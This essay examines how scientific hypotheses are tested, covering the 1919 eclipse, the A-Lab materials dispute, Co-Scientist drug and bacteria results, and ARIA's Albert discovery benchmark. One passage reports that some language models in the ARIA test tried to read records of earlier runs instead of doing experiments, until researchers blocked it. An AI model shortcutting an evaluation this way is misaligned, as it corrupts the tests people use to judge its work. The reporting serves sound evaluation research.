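The 1919 eclipse expeditions show what a good test involves. It starts with a quantity for which rival theories predict different values. For starlight that just grazes the Sun, general relativity predicts a deflection of

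δ = 4GM / (c²R)

where *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius. GM/c² is 1.48 kilometres and *R* is about 696,000 kilometres, so the angle is 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ radians, or 1.75 arcseconds. If light simply fell towards the Sun like a fast Newtonian particle, the angle would be half that, about 0.87.

Einstein had published his figure for the Sun's deflection of starlight in 1915, so nobody could adjust it to fit the photographs of the 1919 eclipse. The team on the island of Príncipe measured 1.61 arcseconds, with even odds that the true value lay within 0.30 of that. With random errors of that size, the result is about four times as probable under Einstein's theory as under the Newtonian one, which is useful evidence but far from decisive.

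The team at Sobral in Brazil used two telescopes. One gave 1.98 arcseconds with a much smaller error, and the other gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers gave the second result little weight because the Sun's heat had spoiled the focus. They had noted the blurring when they developed the plates, before anyone had calculated a deflection, which is evidence against the suspicion that they discarded an unwelcome answer. In 1979 astronomers measured the blurred plates again with a modern machine and got about 1.55. An independent American team had already measured 1.72 at an eclipse in 1922.

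A measurement can also agree with a prediction because the observer knows what to look for. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) mentions the astronomer Walter Adams, who claimed in 1924 to have confirmed another of Einstein's predictions, that gravity reddens light, by studying the dark companion of Sirius. Eddington had predicted a shift equivalent to a speed of about 20 kilometres per second, and Adams reported 21. The modern value is about 80. Eddington had the wrong size for the star, and light from Sirius itself had contaminated Adams's measurement.

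Replication and predictions fixed in advance matter even more when AI systems supply the hypotheses. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and an experiment gives positive results for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. That makes 8 true hypotheses and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of the positive results are correct. If an independent laboratory repeats the experiment on those 58, about 6 true hypotheses and 2 or 3 false ones will test positive again, and 72% of the positive results will be correct.

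Someone who sees only the 58 positive results can't do this calculation, because it depends on how many hypotheses failed. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a public repository where AI systems would have to register every hypothesis before running a simulation or an automated test. People often skip registration because it is extra work, but a program can do it automatically. The repository would also preserve failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish.

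### The A-Lab's disputed materials

Repeating a test doesn't help if the test has the same fault each time. The best-known dispute about an automated laboratory was over such a fault. In November 2023, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that its A-Lab had made 41 of 58 attempted "novel" materials in 17 days.

The targets were crystals that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and X-rayed the products, and another program identified what they had made. If too little of the target had formed, the system tried a different recipe.

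The chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues analyzed the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded in a 2024 paper that it had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the metal atoms were mixed at random, whereas the predicted crystals had each metal in its own fixed position.

X-rays can distinguish the two arrangements, but only if somebody looks for the difference. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly at an angle θ for which

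λ = 2d sin θ

Suppose the layers in a crystal are 0.42 nanometres apart. If two metals alternate from layer to layer, the pattern repeats only every 0.84 nanometres. If they are mixed at random, every layer is the same on average, so the pattern repeats every 0.42 nanometres. Both crystals reflect X-rays of a typical wavelength, 0.154 nanometres, at 10.6 degrees, but only the ordered one also reflects them at 5.3 degrees. That extra reflection can be weak, so a program that checks only whether the strong reflections match the predicted crystal will report success in either case.

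The strong reflections were almost as likely from the old compound as from the new one (a likelihood ratio near 1), so by Bayes' rule they gave little evidence for either. The calculations also could not settle the question, because they covered only ordered crystals, and the heat of a furnace often favours mixing.

Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the A-Lab's software had, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That defence is partly fair, because the robots did carry out syntheses with little human help. But the claim that attracted most attention was that the materials were new, and the X-ray analysis didn't support it.

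Predicting materials is also much easier than making them. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time the paper appeared. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment by Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, which found that the overwhelming majority of GNoME's proposals were not new, not possible to make or not useful. The 736 structures show that the predictions can be right, but they are about 0.03% of the total, and nobody has tried to make most of the rest.

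### Drug candidates tested on cells

Biologists have tested some AI hypotheses more directly. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he chose two candidates based on the literature and decades of experience. Co-Scientist, a Google system in which language-model agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, chose three. Peltz's team used a signalling protein to trigger scarring in cultures of human liver cells, then compared treated cultures with untreated ones. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and encouraged the liver cells to regenerate, while neither of Peltz's helped.

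This is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than Peltz does. If two of the five drugs work and the five are split at random into groups of three and two, both working drugs end up in the group of three 30% of the time. The evidence about the drugs themselves is stronger, because it comes from comparing treated cells with untreated ones. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved for cancer, so doctors know a lot about its side effects. But these results come from cultured liver cells, and roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail.

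FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, took a similar approach with a system called Robin. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes how Robin identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris and suggested a first set of drugs to test. People chose what counted as success and ran all the experiments, using untreated cells as controls. Robin then analysed the results and used them to suggest a second set of drugs, which included the most promising candidate, a glaucoma drug called ripasudil. The experiments measured how much debris the cells took up, which may or may not translate into better eyesight.

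In the most widely reported case, the experiments came before the AI's hypothesis. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. Their unpublished answer was that pieces of bacterial DNA acquire tails from viruses, which let them enter new host species. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations within two days and ranked his team's answer first.

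Because the team's answer was unpublished, this was a fair test of whether the system could find a true hypothesis. But the team had published in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the parts of the answer had already been published in different places. Co-Scientist combined them, which is impressive and fits Yudkowsky's view that existing data contain more than people extract. The team's experiments showed that the first explanation was true and the other four were not, which Co-Scientist's ranking alone couldn't have shown.

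### What ARIA counts as discovery

In each of these cases, a person chose the question, and the model had already read a great deal about the world it concerned. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wanted to know whether models can find rules they have never read about. For *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built five virtual worlds, one each for physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and causal relationships. Each world has around five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. A system called Albert had up to 24 hours to discover them by running experiments with three to six simulated instruments. Several copies of a language model shared the work. For example, one proposed hypotheses, another chose which to test, and a third ran the experiment.

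Rowstron and Chadha count a hidden rule as discovered when Albert's final theory states it in full. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two chemical ones. In physics, ecology and genetics, it found no more than three of the five rules with either model. Scores had risen a great deal over the previous six months, and more capable models have appeared since.

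These results count against Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of getting from observations to new premises, since the models did find rules that contradict what they had read. But the scoring was generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept only the best run. A model that is equally likely to find one, two or three rules averages two per run, but the best of its three runs averages about 2.7. The two researchers also didn't penalize false rules, even though a scientist who announces false laws along with true ones leaves other people to find out which are which.

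Some of the models also tried to read the records of earlier runs instead of doing the experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old records are useful evidence, but it meant the runs were no longer independent, so they blocked it. A published test of an AI hypothesis needs the same precaution, because a model that has already seen the result isn't predicting it.

In a second test, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients using noisy measurements, and each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, while GPT-5.4 ran about 35. When GPT-5.4 could also keep notes on strategy between attempts, it ran about 22. These experiments were simulated, but if each one took a day in a furnace, 159 would take over five months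 and 22 about three weeks.

### The stricter standard of Bisht and colleagues

Bisht and colleagues define autonomous discovery much more strictly, as completing the whole cycle without meaningful human involvement. The cycle includes choosing a problem worth solving, revising hypotheses, carrying out experiments and communicating the results. By that standard AlphaFold was not an autonomous discoverer, because people had set the problem 50 years earlier and decided how to judge the answers. Robin did not qualify either, and nor did Albert, whose designers had decided what there was to find.

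Some researchers argue that current AI systems are useful collaborators but that more computing power won't make them autonomous. One reason they give is that published papers leave out failed experiments and laboratory know-how. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on old laboratory notebooks that included failed reactions, and it predicted the conditions for making certain new crystals better than experienced chemists did. This supports the claim that failures contain useful information. It also suggests that giving AI systems such notebooks could help fill the gap without a new kind of AI.

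Another reason is that the systems often fail to revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs, and revised a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26%. This is a serious weakness in systems meant to learn from experiments, though the models tested predate those of late 2026.

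In their own experiment, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models about 100 research papers, asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one, and measured how similar the answers were. On the papers about materials, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Asking ten models for one hypothesis each, instead of asking one model for ten, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6.

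Asking several models provides less variety than one might hope, which matters if van Fraassen is right that the true hypothesis may be one that nobody has proposed. It is unclear whether people would do better, since ten specialists who had read the same paper might also suggest similar next steps. Bisht and colleagues blame the similarity on training that rewards answers people like. The evidence fits that explanation, but the models could also give similar answers because they were all trained on the same literature.

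Cornelio and colleagues recommend checking AI hypotheses against accepted theory before testing them, which would avoid many pointless experiments. They give Dan Shechtman's discovery of quasicrystals as an example of a result that such systems might reject. In 1982 he saw a pattern with fivefold symmetry, which a theorem rules out for any crystal whose structure repeats regularly. The theorem was correct, but his material was ordered without repeating. A filter that treated "all crystals repeat" as an axiom would have rejected his result.

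### A growing queue of hypotheses

Filtering hypotheses before testing them looks attractive because laboratories are short of time to test them all. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

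The survey records scientists' beliefs about their backlogs, not counts of hypotheses. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the participants came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. A quarter of the participants also reported a shrinking backlog, which few should have done if AI simply produced ideas faster than anyone could test them.

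Nearly nine in ten of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Codreanu said that the survey didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were, though he suspects that many are worth considering (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). About half of the scientists said that AI pushed their own work towards safer projects.

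A growing backlog can be a sign of progress, however. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year, and 10% of its hypotheses are correct. Before using AI, it thought of 20 a year, tested them all and made two discoveries. With AI it thinks of 40, of which four are correct, and its backlog grows by 20 a year. If it picks 20 of the 40 at random, it still makes two discoveries on average. But if someone can rank the hypotheses well enough to put three of the four correct ones in the top 20, it makes three discoveries with the same number of tests. The benefit of AI then depends mostly on the ranking, and only test results can show whether the ranking is good.

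### Experiments designed by computers

AI can also help design more informative tests. An experiment is most useful when it splits the remaining hypotheses in half, as with Yudkowsky's bits. Ten such experiments can single out one of 1,024 hypotheses, while testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. Few real problems divide so neatly, but computers are good at searching for the experiment that best separates the candidates.

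*esQueranto* (2026) reports that researchers have built several computer-designed experiments in quantum optics. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, from September 2026, describes how this began with Mario Krenn, then a student in Vienna. He and his group could not find an arrangement of their optical equipment that would produce the quantum effect they wanted. Krenn described each component mathematically and spent a few hours writing a program to search through combinations. By the next morning, it had found a solution.

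Krenn later worked with the physicists who run LIGO, the American gravitational-wave detectors, on a program called Urania. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes how the program searches for new detector designs. According to Quanta Magazine, it was initially free to design detectors hundreds of kilometres long with thousands of parts, and the results looked outlandish. The physicists eventually worked out that one design was so good because it sent the light around an extra ring about three kilometres long, which reduced quantum noise. Russian theorists had identified the principle decades earlier, but nobody had tried it.

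The team estimated that this idea would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive if it had been available when LIGO was built. The strength of a gravitational wave is inversely proportional to distance, so a detector that is 10% more sensitive can detect collisions 10% further away in every direction. That covers 1.1³, or about 1.33, times as much space, and a 15% gain covers about 1.52 times as much. About a third to a half more black hole collisions would therefore come within range each year.

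Designs that nobody understands are hard to trust or improve. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) describes a newer system from Krenn's group that writes a short computer program to generate designs. A physicist can read the program and see the idea behind a family of experiments.

In all these cases, the computer used known laws to predict what a design would do. It can therefore find a better way to measure something that theory already describes, but its predictions could be wrong if the experiment reaches conditions where the theory fails. Physicists often most want to know whether the theory fails, and they still have to build the apparatus to find out.

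Automated laboratories could then run more of the experiments, though they are expensive. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in them. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories can still run only limited kinds of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

Automating an experiment doesn't make cells grow faster. If a test takes two weeks of human work and six weeks of growth, automating all the work would shorten it from eight weeks to six, a saving of only 25%. Robots could still run a hundred such tests in parallel and quickly clear a backlog of unrelated hypotheses. They help much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because five rounds in a row would still take 30 weeks instead of 40.

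Robots and better designs cannot yet test a theory like Chandrasekaran's, because its new prediction concerns areas far too small for any instrument to measure. Somebody would first have to derive a consequence at a measurable scale. AI systems may be able to help with that derivation, since it is a calculation.
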